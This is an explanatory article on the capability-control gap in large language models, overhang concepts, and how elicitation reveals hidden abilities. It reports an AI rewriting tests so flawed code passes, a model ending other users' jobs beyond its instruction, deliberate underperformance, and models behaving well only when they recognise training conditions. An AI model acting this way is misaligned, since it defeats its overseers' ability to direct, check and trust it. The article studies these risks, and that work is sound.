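# The Capability-Control Gap in Large Language Models and the Idea of a Power Overhang

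## What the capability-control gap is

The capability-control gap is the difference between what a large language model can do and how reliably its developers can make it do what they intend. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce and work with language. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models, which include Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The size of the gap varies by task. If a model can summarise a contract and almost always does so as its developers intended, the gap for that task is small. The same model has a large gap for breaking into computer networks if it is able to do so and its developers cannot predict with any confidence when it might try.

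The term appears mostly in arguments about risk. Writers who use it often hold that capability grows faster than control, and "power overhang" is a loose phrase for the capability that control has yet to match. There is also evidence that larger models are easier to direct in some respects, which would count against this view. Both claims are empirical, but they are hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure either capability or control.

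### How a model gets its abilities

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they feed text, much of it from the internet, to a neural network. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, with a number called a weight setting the strength of each connection. The network processes a text one word at a time and estimates how likely each possible next word is, a task that Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, likens to autocomplete. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly so that the network gives the word that actually came next a higher probability in similar contexts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, report that pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised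 chips for weeks or months.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a list of instructions, it is likely to write more instructions. Post-training turns it into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that scored well. The score may come from people who compare answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the result is correct. Post-training therefore shapes how the model behaves and also makes it better at some things. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers then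 build the model into a larger system with a chat window, filters, web access and software that lets it carry out long, multi-step tasks.

Pre-training trains a network only to predict the next word. The network picks up whatever abilities help with that, including grammar, arithmetic, French and a good deal of computer programming, without developers specifying them. Developers can forecast how well a model will predict text. Before OpenAI trained GPT-4, it accurately predicted the model's average error on this task by fitting a trend to smaller models that together used about 0.1% of the computing resources. But developers cannot infer from average error which skills will appear. Bowman compares a laboratory training a larger model to a customer buying a "mystery box". The laboratory can be confident that the model will have valuable new abilities but can say little in advance about which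 ones.

The GPT series illustrates this. The designs of the original GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 hardly differ, yet the first could do little more than label text, while GPT-3, trained with roughly 20,000 times as much computation, was useful across a wide range of language tasks. Researchers seem to have noticed only after training that GPT-3 could learn a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt. On BIG-Bench, a collection of 202 test tasks, overall performance tends to rise with scale, but performance on a single task may rise steadily, jump, stay flat or fall. Researchers dispute how sudden the jumps are, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the discussion of "emergent" abilities lacks a formal definition. However sudden the jumps are, a smooth forecast of average performance doesn't show which particular skills a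 model will have.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of a scheme to give selected organisations the model for defensive work, attributes the skill to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of that scheme, reports that Anthropic did not train the model for this skill, and that it solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier.

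Developers can foresee an ability they did not train for. Anthropic wanted a model that was good at programming, and a model that reads code well enough to repair it will also detect where the code breaks. Developers choose broad directions, but the particular abilities develop together, including some the developers would have left out if they could.

### Capability, propensity, alignment and control

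Capability is what a model can accomplish when it is trying and someone uses it well, whether or not anyone has yet seen it do so. For example, a model may fail a set of programming problems when given a bare request, but solve them once the user adds two worked examples to the prompt. The model already had the capability, and the examples brought it out, a process researchers call elicitation. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines capability more loosely, tying it to performance "in specific conditions". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reserves the word for what a system can do with the best elicitation and sufficient resources, and warns that this may differ greatly from what it does in realistic conditions. The stricter definition suits the capability-control gap better, because developers have to account for what a determined user could get out of a model as well as what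 an ordinary user does.

*Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), a small experiment, shows the difference between having an ability and displaying it. It gave three models storytelling and problem-solving tasks and looked for "non-causal" content, such as supernatural elements, which the models had learned but did not put into their answers. When asked outright for such content in 90 separate trials, the models supplied it 80–87% of the time. Those trials were exploratory and not preregistered, so they are evidence that the models had the ability, but a poor guide to how reliably the ability can be called up.

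A model's propensity is how often it tends to do something, as opposed to whether it can. Sycophancy, the habit of flattering the user, is a familiar example. Any current model can write that a bad poem is good, and its propensity is how often it does so when the poet asks for an honest opinion. Discussions of safety usually focus on worse habits than flattery. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the word to how often, and why, AI systems use abilities that undermine human control.

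Tests often fail to separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. A model that answers a chemistry question wrongly may not know the chemistry, or it may know it and hold back. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* lists this as a basic flaw of benchmarks, because the score is the same either way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adds that neither more nor less of a propensity need be better. It models the chance of success at a task as a hill-shaped curve, which is high only while the propensity stays within a certain range. A coding assistant, for example, will eventually delete something important if it never asks permission, and will finish nothing if it asks at every line.

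Alignment concerns whether a model's propensities fit what people want from it. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair code that fails a test, and the model rewrites the test so that the faulty code passes. The model was capable enough, and it interpreted the request well enough to identify what would count as a pass, but it used its capabilities for something the programmer did not want.

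Control here means how reliably developers can predict, direct, limit and correct what a model does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview, describes a failure of control in a passage reproduced in the online post *claude mythos system card preview*. A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one particular evaluation job on a shared server. The model ended similar jobs for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful about this. It had the skills the task required, but the instruction and the warnings did not limit it to the one job.

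Alignment and control overlap, and good alignment makes control easier, but it is possible to have one without the other. Alignment is a property of the model, while control also depends on things outside it, such as the model's permissions, the monitoring around it and the means of stopping it. A human reviewer is part of control only if the reviewer has usable evidence, time to look at it and the power to change the outcome. Better alignment also does not guarantee lower risk. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date, but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Anthropic explained the apparent contradiction by comparing the model to mountain guides, who are more careful than novices but lead their clients to more dangerous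 places. A model that misbehaves less often can still pose a higher risk if each instance of misbehaviour could do more damage.

The capability-control gap is easily confused with "loss of control" and "AI control". "Loss of control" is the extreme case, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes assessing that risk as much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. The cancelled evaluation jobs are evidence of a gap but fall far short of a loss of control. "AI control" is research on safeguards meant to hold even if a model is working against them, which is one part of control in the broader sense.

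"Capability control" sounds the most like "capability-control gap" but means something different. In older writing it means confining an AI system, for instance by running it on an isolated computer or giving it an emergency off switch. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) uses it for measures that inhibit or erase specific abilities so that nobody can bring them out by any means. The paper contrasts this with alignment, which depends on context. A question that is fine in a classroom may be unacceptable elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by disguising harmful requests as lessons. Capability control would set hard limits that hold in every context, and the paper's example is a limit on detailed guidance for making human pathogens more lethal. Developers can try to enforce such limits by filtering the training text, altering the weights, or placing guardrails around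 the finished system. *Position* argues for using all three together because each fails in its own way.

Suppressing an ability is different from removing it. A model that has learned to refuse a request usually keeps the ability to fulfill it, and a skilled user may recover that ability. Unlearning methods aim to remove the ability, but they can leave traces from which it later returns. Removal would reduce what the model can do without improving developers' control over the rest. Suppression leaves the capability in place and restricts access to it, so it narrows the gap only as far as the restriction is reliable.

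### The gap as a formula

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October, write the gap as a subtraction:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here t is time and C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems in a particular setting. C_control(t) stands for the combined capacity of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. This is a wider notion of control than the developers' own. It covers prevention only and leaves out recovery after a disaster, which they treat separately. If the first quantity rises faster than the second, G grows:

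dG/dt = dC_AI/dt − dC_control/dt > 0

The inequality follows arithmetically from how Sienicki and Sienicki define G, as they acknowledge, and is not evidence that capability is actually outrunning control.

Sienicki and Sienicki's main reservation about the formula is that capability and control have no common scale, so subtracting one from the other is like subtracting the number of alarms in a building from the height of its walls. The subtraction would be meaningful only if capability were expressed as the demands it places on particular safeguards, and control as the capacity of those safeguards to meet them. Converting two unrelated scores to a range from 0 to 1 does not help, because the choice of scales and weights would still determine how big the gap looked and how fast it seemed to grow. A single total can also mislead by averaging. For example, better filters for dangerous questions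 might raise the overall control score while nobody monitored an agent with access to a payment system. Sienicki and Sienicki would keep separate requirements for separate kinds of failure, and they treat the formula as conceptual notation for organising questions.

Even with a justified scale, the size of the gap would not settle whether an arrangement was safe. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore introduce a threshold of adequacy, G_crit, the point at which a given set of safeguards no longer meets the requirements for the behaviour it is supposed to contain. They do not give it a value. If it were 10, to take an invented number, a gap that grew from 2 to 5 would more than double but stay within the margin. A gap that stayed at 12 would be unsafe throughout, and one that shrank from 20 to 15 would be improving but still inadequate. We can safely infer only that a gap that starts below a fixed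 threshold and does not grow will stay below it, provided the measures capture the failures that matter. Crossing the threshold would show that control is deficient, but it would be far from proof that a catastrophe follows.

The threshold also applies to a particular deployment, not to a model in general. The same model may be adequately controlled when it drafts letters that a person reads before sending, but badly under-controlled when it can move money without approval. Control can even weaken while capability stays the same. If a company connects an existing model to a tool that nobody has tested it with, the safeguards are then based on incomplete knowledge of what the system may do.

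Timing is a problem of its own. Sienicki and Sienicki speak of control lag when consequential changes arrive faster than the responses to them, and they write it as

τ_capability < τ_response

where the left side is the usual interval between important changes to a system and the right side is the time it takes to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. If a developer ships a significant update every two months and needs three months to test one properly, the tests will always describe a system that has already changed. That does not by itself mean that safeguards fail or that the gap widens. Existing restrictions may already cover the change, or the developer may hold the release back until the response is ready.

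Claude Mythos Preview illustrates both the lag and the remedy. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recounts that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before it let staff use the model widely as an agent. The review was too short to reveal the most worrying behaviour, which came to light only later, in monitored internal use. Outside the company, Anthropic partly made up for inadequate safeguards by restricting access, as Sienicki and Sienicki suggest a developer can do. In April 2026 it announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available, because it still needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it limited access to organisations that would use the model for defence. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access for qualifying security professionals, which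 included a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

### What a claim about the gap has to measure

*Artificial Intelligence and the Control Deficit* (2026), a preprint from April, makes the much bolder claim that the gap is structural, not temporary. It argues that capability grows efficiently with computing power and data, whereas control depends on understanding, exact specification of what people want, and institutions, all of which develop slowly. That is plausible, but the preprint also builds its conclusion into its definition of the gap as the *widening* mismatch between capability and control. A gap that narrowed would therefore not be a capability-control gap, and no evidence could count against the claim.

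To support the claim empirically, someone would need to choose measures of capability and control before looking at the results, then track both across several generations of models. Even a long record of widening would only establish a trend. The gap might be widening because companies put most of their staff and computing power into capability, and a different budget could remove that cause. A structural gap would persist even if control received comparable resources. Establishing one requires either testing that condition or demonstrating a mechanism that prevents additional computing power from improving control. No such mechanism is obvious. Bowman observed in 2023 that many techniques for steering models work better on larger ones, at least for simple tasks. But he also observed that more capable models are better at recognising the circumstances of their training and may learn to behave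 as expected only in those circumstances.

The choice of measure can reverse the answer. In an invented example, last year's model could do tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and on 4% of them it did something its developers did not intend. This year's model can do eight-hour tasks and fails in this way on 1% of them. Task length is a common measure of capability, and Bengio and colleagues use it for coding agents. Failures per task stand in for control here, though they capture only part of it.

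We can compare the two changes by counting doublings. Capability rose from one hour to eight, which is three doublings. The failure rate fell from 4% to 1%, which is two halvings, so reliability doubled twice. The gap widened because capability doubled one more time than reliability did.

Measured per hour of work, the failure rate fell from 4% last year to 0.125% this year (1% over eight hours), a 32-fold drop. By this measure, reliability doubled five times while capability doubled three times, so the gap narrowed. The improvement also holds for tasks of the same length. If last year's model had been able to work for eight hours at its old hourly failure rate, it would have failed on about 28% of the tasks, compared with 1% for the new model.

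The two counts differ because longer tasks spread each failure over more hours, which holds for other numbers too. Let c be the number of doublings in task length and r the number of halvings of failures per task. Measured per task, the gap changes by c − r, which here is 3 − 2 = +1. Measured per hour, reliability improves by r + c, so the gap changes by c − (r + c) = −r, which here is −2. By the per-hour measure, then, the gap narrows whenever failures per task fall at all, however fast task length grows. Choosing that measure rules out most of the ways the gap could widen before any data is collected.

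Other measures are just as defensible. If a failure ruins the whole task, the average work lost per task has doubled, from 2.4 minutes with last year's model to 4.8 with this year's. A firm that buys work by the hour has reason to care about failures per hour. Someone who worries about a single disastrous action will care how much damage one failure can do, which neither rate measures.

Developers have not agreed even on how to measure capability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* compares how two of them defined a worrying level of ability at AI research in 2025. Anthropic asked whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind asked whether AI had already sped up AI development substantially beyond its historical rate. A model might meet either definition without meeting the other. Anyone who claims that the gap is widening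 or narrowing therefore has to specify which ability and which failures they are measuring, and whether they measure failures per task, per hour or by the harm caused.

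## What "overhang" means and what a power overhang adds

In writing about AI, an overhang is a stock of something useful that people have built up but not yet used. A bottleneck holds it back. Once the bottleneck goes, the whole stock becomes available at once, so a period of slow progress may end in a jump. A power overhang fits this pattern only in part. The established senses differ in what plays each role:

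| Term | What builds up | What holds it back | What releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang | Computing power | Nobody knows how to write the software | A working method |
| AI overhang (2020) | Money that companies could spend on larger models | Doubt that larger models would pay | A convincing demonstration |
| Capability overhang (undiscovered) | Abilities in a finished model | Nobody has found them | Experiments by users |
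| Capability overhang (unused) | Abilities that people could already use | Habit, cost and lack of skill | Wider and deeper use |
| Agency overhang | Skill at short tasks | Weak planning and follow-through | Training or software that supplies planning |
| Power overhang | Abilities that developers cannot reliably direct | Limits on access and autonomy | Permission |

### Computing power and money

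The phrase "hardware overhang" goes back at least to October 2010, when Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg spoke at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), examined a forecast by several AI researchers that hardware would soon match the human brain at low cost, that the software would probably follow within two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore exist before 2060. In a blog post the day after the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg objected that people could have fast hardware without knowing how to run an AI on it. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved to match. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that have to happen in sequence. If so, 10,000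 researchers working for one year would probably not achieve more than 1,000 working for ten.

Suppose hardware is the limit. A laboratory then builds the first human-level AI as soon as it can afford a machine large enough to run it, and it has little computing power left for more copies. If software is the limit, hardware keeps getting cheaper for years while everyone waits for the missing idea. Let affordable computing power double every T years, and let the software arrive d years after the laboratory could first have afforded to run one copy. On the day it arrives, the laboratory can run

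N = 2^(d/T)

copies. With a doubling time of two years, a delay of 20 years gives 2^10, or 1,024 copies, while no delay gives one. (These numbers are invented; the laboratory could also run fewer copies at higher speed.) The talk's conclusion looks odd at first. Someone who is pessimistic about software should expect human-level AI to come late, but then to improve very sharply and catch most societies unprepared.

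Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a much wider readership. Bostrom discusses hardware as one influence on "recalcitrance", meaning how strongly a system resists further improvement. Recalcitrance is low if a project can grow many times over just by buying more machines. The book describes existing human writing as a similar stock, which a capable system could read very quickly. Developers have since used much of it in pre-training.

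A hardware overhang can also arise as soon as training ends, because training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A laboratory that has just finished training therefore has enough machines to run a great many copies. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* used this argument, with borrowed rough estimates of 10^30 operations to train a human-level system and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. If the training took a year, the same machines could then run about 300 million copies (10^30 divided by 10^14, then by the 32 million seconds in a year). The estimate does not cover whether anyone could find useful work for that many copies at short notice.

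Money can create an overhang just as hardware can. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, Andy Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, estimated that the model had cost about $5 million in computing power and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were together spending about $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so any of them could plausibly have put $1 billion into a model 100 times larger. Jones thought they hadn't done so because their executives regarded language processing as blue-sky research. He worried that GPT-3 would change their minds and that projects 100 times larger would follow within months.

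Jones also warned that several companies scaling up at once could exhaust the supply of chips, and that linking hundreds of thousands of chips for a single training run was a different problem from linking 500. The overhang was real, but companies took years to use it. Two years after the post, a commenter wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratories at the time, had moved enormously towards scaling. OpenAI announced GPT-4 only in March 2023. Removing one bottleneck makes a jump possible, but the next bottleneck may still slow it down.

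### Abilities that people have not found or not used

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, used "overhang" to describe the undiscovered abilities of a finished model. When GPT-4 came out, Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 321* that it had a capability overhang, "like GPT-3 before it". GPT-4 did much better on difficult tests and could take in images and much longer texts, but neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what it could do. Clark expected users to find the rest over the coming years through "collective discovery". Until they did, nobody could list all the ways the model might be misused.

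An overhang of this sort would normally shrink slowly as many people try many things, though one widely shared technique could quickly make a large part of it usable. How much undiscovered ability models have is a separate, empirical question.

By January 2026 OpenAI was using the same phrase for something else. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. Its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) compares what the systems can do with the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Osborne (2026), who runs the company's programme for governments, describes the gap in *How countries can end the capability overhang* as one between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. The term had spread through the business world by then. Fortune (2026) reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's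 finance chief, kept encountering it at that month's World Economic Forum in Davos.

OpenAI's definitions are not equivalent, and its main measurement fits Osborne's best. The company counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates while it works towards an answer. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user, and the average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many. Because this measure compares users with one another, the gap would vanish if heavy users cut back to the median, even though nobody would be using the models any better. OpenAI concedes that the measure does not capture the upper limit of what the tools can do. Its figures on business customers are more direct evidence of unused ability. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise in a given month, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had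 never used reasoning.

Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* pointed out that the company's warning is also advertising, and that AI may not be ready for use everywhere. The second point bears on control, because a firm may leave a model's ability unused when it cannot rely on the model to do what it is supposed to do. Slow adoption would then result partly from a lack of control.

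OpenAI worries that an overhang means lost productivity, and its remedy is for more people to use the tools more deeply and delegate whole tasks to them. Someone worried about safety could ask, before handing over those tasks, whether anyone can direct the unused ability. If nobody can, OpenAI's remedy would make that ability dangerous.

### Planning as the missing piece

*The Agency Overhang*, a post published online soon after GPT-4's release, pointed out that GPT-4 was better than people at several kinds of quick mental work but could not carry out a long plan, such as running a software company. Enthusiasts were already trying to fix this with scaffolding, software that surrounds a model and organises its work. One such program, AutoGPT, had the model write its own next instruction and could also let it store notes and check whether the last step had worked. The post warned that better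 scaffolding or new training could supply the missing planning ability within weeks or months, making fairly harmless systems extremely dangerous before people noticed. Anyone could run these experiments, which needed little computing power. Within a day of AutoGPT's release, someone had told it to cause as much destruction and suffering as possible.

The early scaffolds mostly failed. Models did get better at long tasks, but the improvement was steadier than the post had warned. According to OpenAI, the leading models of 2022 could reliably complete tasks that take an expert about one minute, and by January 2026 the figure was more than 30 minutes, after doubling roughly every seven months. This growth is not a clean test of the agency overhang, because the models improved along with the scaffolding.

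Larks (2024), in *LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, described a variant in which one system has the planning ability and another has the goals. A future agent would not have to be good at planning if it could consult a language model that was. The post tentatively suggested speeding up research on agents and slowing down the models they would consult, so that agents arrive while those models are still weak planners. *The Agency Overhang* called for a stop to training more powerful models, but it argued that rushing to build agents would only make people less safe.

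### Control as the missing piece

"Power overhang" is only a descriptive phrase, and no authoritative source defines it. "Power" here means what the model is able to do. The closest published expression is "power play overhang", which one post on the discussion site LessWrong uses as a new name for agency overhang. That post draws on accounts of how people take administrative and political control, so it uses "power" to mean something a system might seize.

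In a hardware overhang, computing power goes unused because the software to exploit it is missing, and the arrival of that software releases the overhang. In a power overhang, adequate control over the model's abilities is missing, but limits on access and autonomy are what hold those abilities back. Improving control would shrink the overhang, while granting more access would release it. A company can therefore release a power overhang by signing a contract or changing a setting, without discovering anything.

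A power overhang can exist even when the capability is publicly known. Anthropic publicised Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws but restricted access to the model because it lacked safeguards.

Bengio and colleagues make a similar separation in their discussion of loss of control. They list abilities that could help a system undermine the measures meant to contain it, among them deception and the ability to make and maintain copies of itself. They then treat an enabling deployment environment as a further factor. Sienicki and Sienicki put the relationship schematically:

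capability + autonomy + access → potential for consequential external action

The plus signs mark a combination, not a sum, and the arrow does not mean that harm will follow.

The "oversight gap" is a related idea with a firmer definition, from research on how far AI can take over AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines it as the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets, where oversight means understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Both quantities are amounts of oversight, so the definition avoids Sienicki and Sienicki's objection to subtracting control from capability, although someone would still have to work out how much oversight is enough. Automation could widen the gap, for example by producing more work than people can review, or narrow it by giving reviewers better tools.

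The best evidence on how release happens comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed the use of its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across the launches of new models, which suggests that it came partly from people using ability the models already had.

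Users also loosened their supervision as they gained experience. They let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions when they were new, and in more than 40% by their 750th session. Over a similar span, they went from interrupting it in 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching and stepping in. On that reading, the agent's access grew gradually and some control grew with it.

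The study covers one product, used mostly by programmers. "Can handle" is a judgement about how well the extra autonomy would turn out. A power overhang arises when that judgement is wrong or when nobody has grounds for making it.

So a power overhang need not be released suddenly, even though the word "overhang" suggests it. A developer can widen access in stages, as slowly as it likes, and stop if the safeguards prove inadequate. But if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the release is sudden and usually permanent, because the developer can no longer withdraw access.

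### Three test cases

The clearest case of a power overhang is a model that is expert at breaking into networks, runs on a computer with no outside connection, and could not be reliably directed by its developers once connected. The model already has the ability, but it cannot use it until someone connects the computer to a network. This is a capability overhang in OpenAI's sense, because hardly anyone gets any value from the model, but it is one in Clark's sense only if people have tested the model too little to know what it can do. The isolation may be less complete than it looks. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a model that only produces text has indirect influence when people rely on its recommendations.

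The condition about its developers matters because the offline model may have almost no capability-control gap in its present setting, where isolation is a strong form of control. Anyone who calls it a power overhang is predicting a gap in some other setting and has to specify which one, since connecting the model to a practice network is very different from connecting it to a bank.

A shop might let a mediocre model issue refunds without approval. If the model wrongly grants 2% of 10,000 requests a day, the shop pays 200 refunds a day that it shouldn't. This is a capability-control gap, since broad access and poor oversight can give even a limited model considerable influence. The example involves no power overhang, though, because the shop is already using whatever ability the model has. The shop could fix most of the problem by letting the model read customer records and recommend refunds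 but not pay them.

The shop does have a different sort of stock, the permissions already in place that a better model could use. None of the established terms covers it. If the shop later installs a stronger model and leaves the settings alone, the new abilities come with full access from the first day, without anyone separately deciding to grant it. Such swaps are easy. *The Agency Overhang* noted in 2023 that people were building agent scaffolds to work with any underlying model.

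An old model that gains a new tool is harder to classify because the type of overhang depends on what the tool contributes. If the tool is scaffolding that lets the model carry out plans it could previously only describe, it releases an agency overhang. If the tool shows that the model is good at something nobody had thought to try, the case is a capability overhang in Clark's sense. If the developers knew about the ability and had withheld the tool because they lacked safeguards, it is a power overhang.

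A gain from adding a tool may not be an overhang at all. A model connected to a calculator gets its sums right because the calculator does them, not because the model had an unused ability to do arithmetic. One way to tell is to give the same tool to a much weaker model. If the results are about as good, most of the ability came from the tool.

In any of these cases, testing the model without the tool is no longer enough. For example, *The Agency Overhang*, written before GPT-5 was released, suggested that GPT-5 might pose no large risk on its own but still show dangerous capabilities inside a powerful scaffold.

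## Whether models have abilities that nobody has found

Passing a fair test shows that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because someone else might get it to succeed with a different prompt, other tools or more computing time. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI for cyberattacks, therefore treats a developer's evaluation of its own model as a lower bound on what the model can do.

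Let S(m) be the score that a model gets with elicitation method m, and let C be the best score that any method could get. Testers who have tried n methods know that

C ≥ max(S(m₁), …, S(mₙ))

Trying another method can raise the maximum on the right-hand side but never lower it. The elicitation gap is the difference between C and that maximum. Nobody can calculate it directly, because nobody knows C.

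A benchmark score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model used that ability to get the score. Bengio and colleagues point out that many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer using shortcuts, and the score then overstates the ability.

An average success rate can also hide an ability. Suppose a model breaks into a test system in 5% of its attempts. An attacker who can see whether an attempt worked can keep trying, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that agents may also fail because of a policy refusal, a CAPTCHA or a broken server. A person can clear such obstacles by hand in a few runs but not across hundreds of tasks, so the paper favours small samples for finding the upper limit of what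 agents can do.

A claim about a model's ability should state the methods behind it. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, most such claims don't, so they apply only to a particular test configuration.

Models can also underperform on purpose, although the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had detected this only where researchers induced it, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It is unsettled whether further training recovers the hidden ability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the effectiveness of elicitation as a messy empirical question, and one concern it raises is that training on examples may need more examples than testers have.

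### How elicitation raises the bound

The easiest method is to change the prompt. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, users found that it solved more arithmetic and word problems when they got it to work step by step. A network does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it produces, so it can do more calculation by writing out the steps than by answering at once. Each intermediate result also becomes part of the text from which it produces the next step.

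Tools and scaffolding can also raise the score, though small details matter. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, adapted a published agent design for experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The agent performed very poorly until METR added code to cut off overlong output and stop commands that ran for too long. Testers can also fine-tune the model, which changes its weights, for example by training it on worked solutions. Or they can use more computing time on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or by generating many answers and picking the best.

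These gains are hard to compare because researchers measure them on different tests. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times as much computing power it would take to train a model that performs equally well without the enhancement. One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was more than 20.

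Davidson and colleagues estimated gains like these from published results:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
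| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Scaffolding that runs the model as an agent | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science and engineering, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | 1 |

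Most of the 14 enhancements in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training, and they were also cheap. The survey put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million. Fine-tuning such a model for 0.1% of that, the share Toolformer needed, would cost about $50,000, which many more people could afford.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. An enhancement usually helps with a narrow range of tasks, while extra pre-training helps with most. Their measure also counts improvements that do not come from ability already in the model. For example, part of Toolformer's gain came from its calculator, and fine-tuning that uses 10% of the original computing power can teach a model new mathematics. Prompting gives the clearest evidence of hidden ability, because it does not change the weights and, in the step-by-step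 case, adds almost no outside information.

A newer estimate covers reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares OpenAI's o1, the first such model, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. It estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science questions. Estimates for Anthropic's models range from 1 to 100 times, with a central figure of about 10, although the reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the computing power used.

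In Anthropic's models, the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. Such gains multiply, so each was worth roughly a factor of three. Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on, and it calls the estimates highly uncertain. About 10% of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement. The gains were largest in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

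AISI spent two weeks improving the prompts, tools and structure around one leading model, without retraining it, and raised the model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The new setup also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text that the old setup needed. A determined attacker might spend months on such improvements.

### The dispute over the elicitation overhang

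In the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*, Gabriel Alfour argued that companies build each generation of models before they have properly studied the last. People found most of GPT-3's known abilities only after its release, by experimenting with prompts, writing better scaffolding and inspecting the model's internals. Companies could finish studying one model before starting the next, but they are racing one another, and far more research goes into strengthening the newest models than into studying old ones. Alfour concluded that the newest models therefore have a lot of untapped ability.

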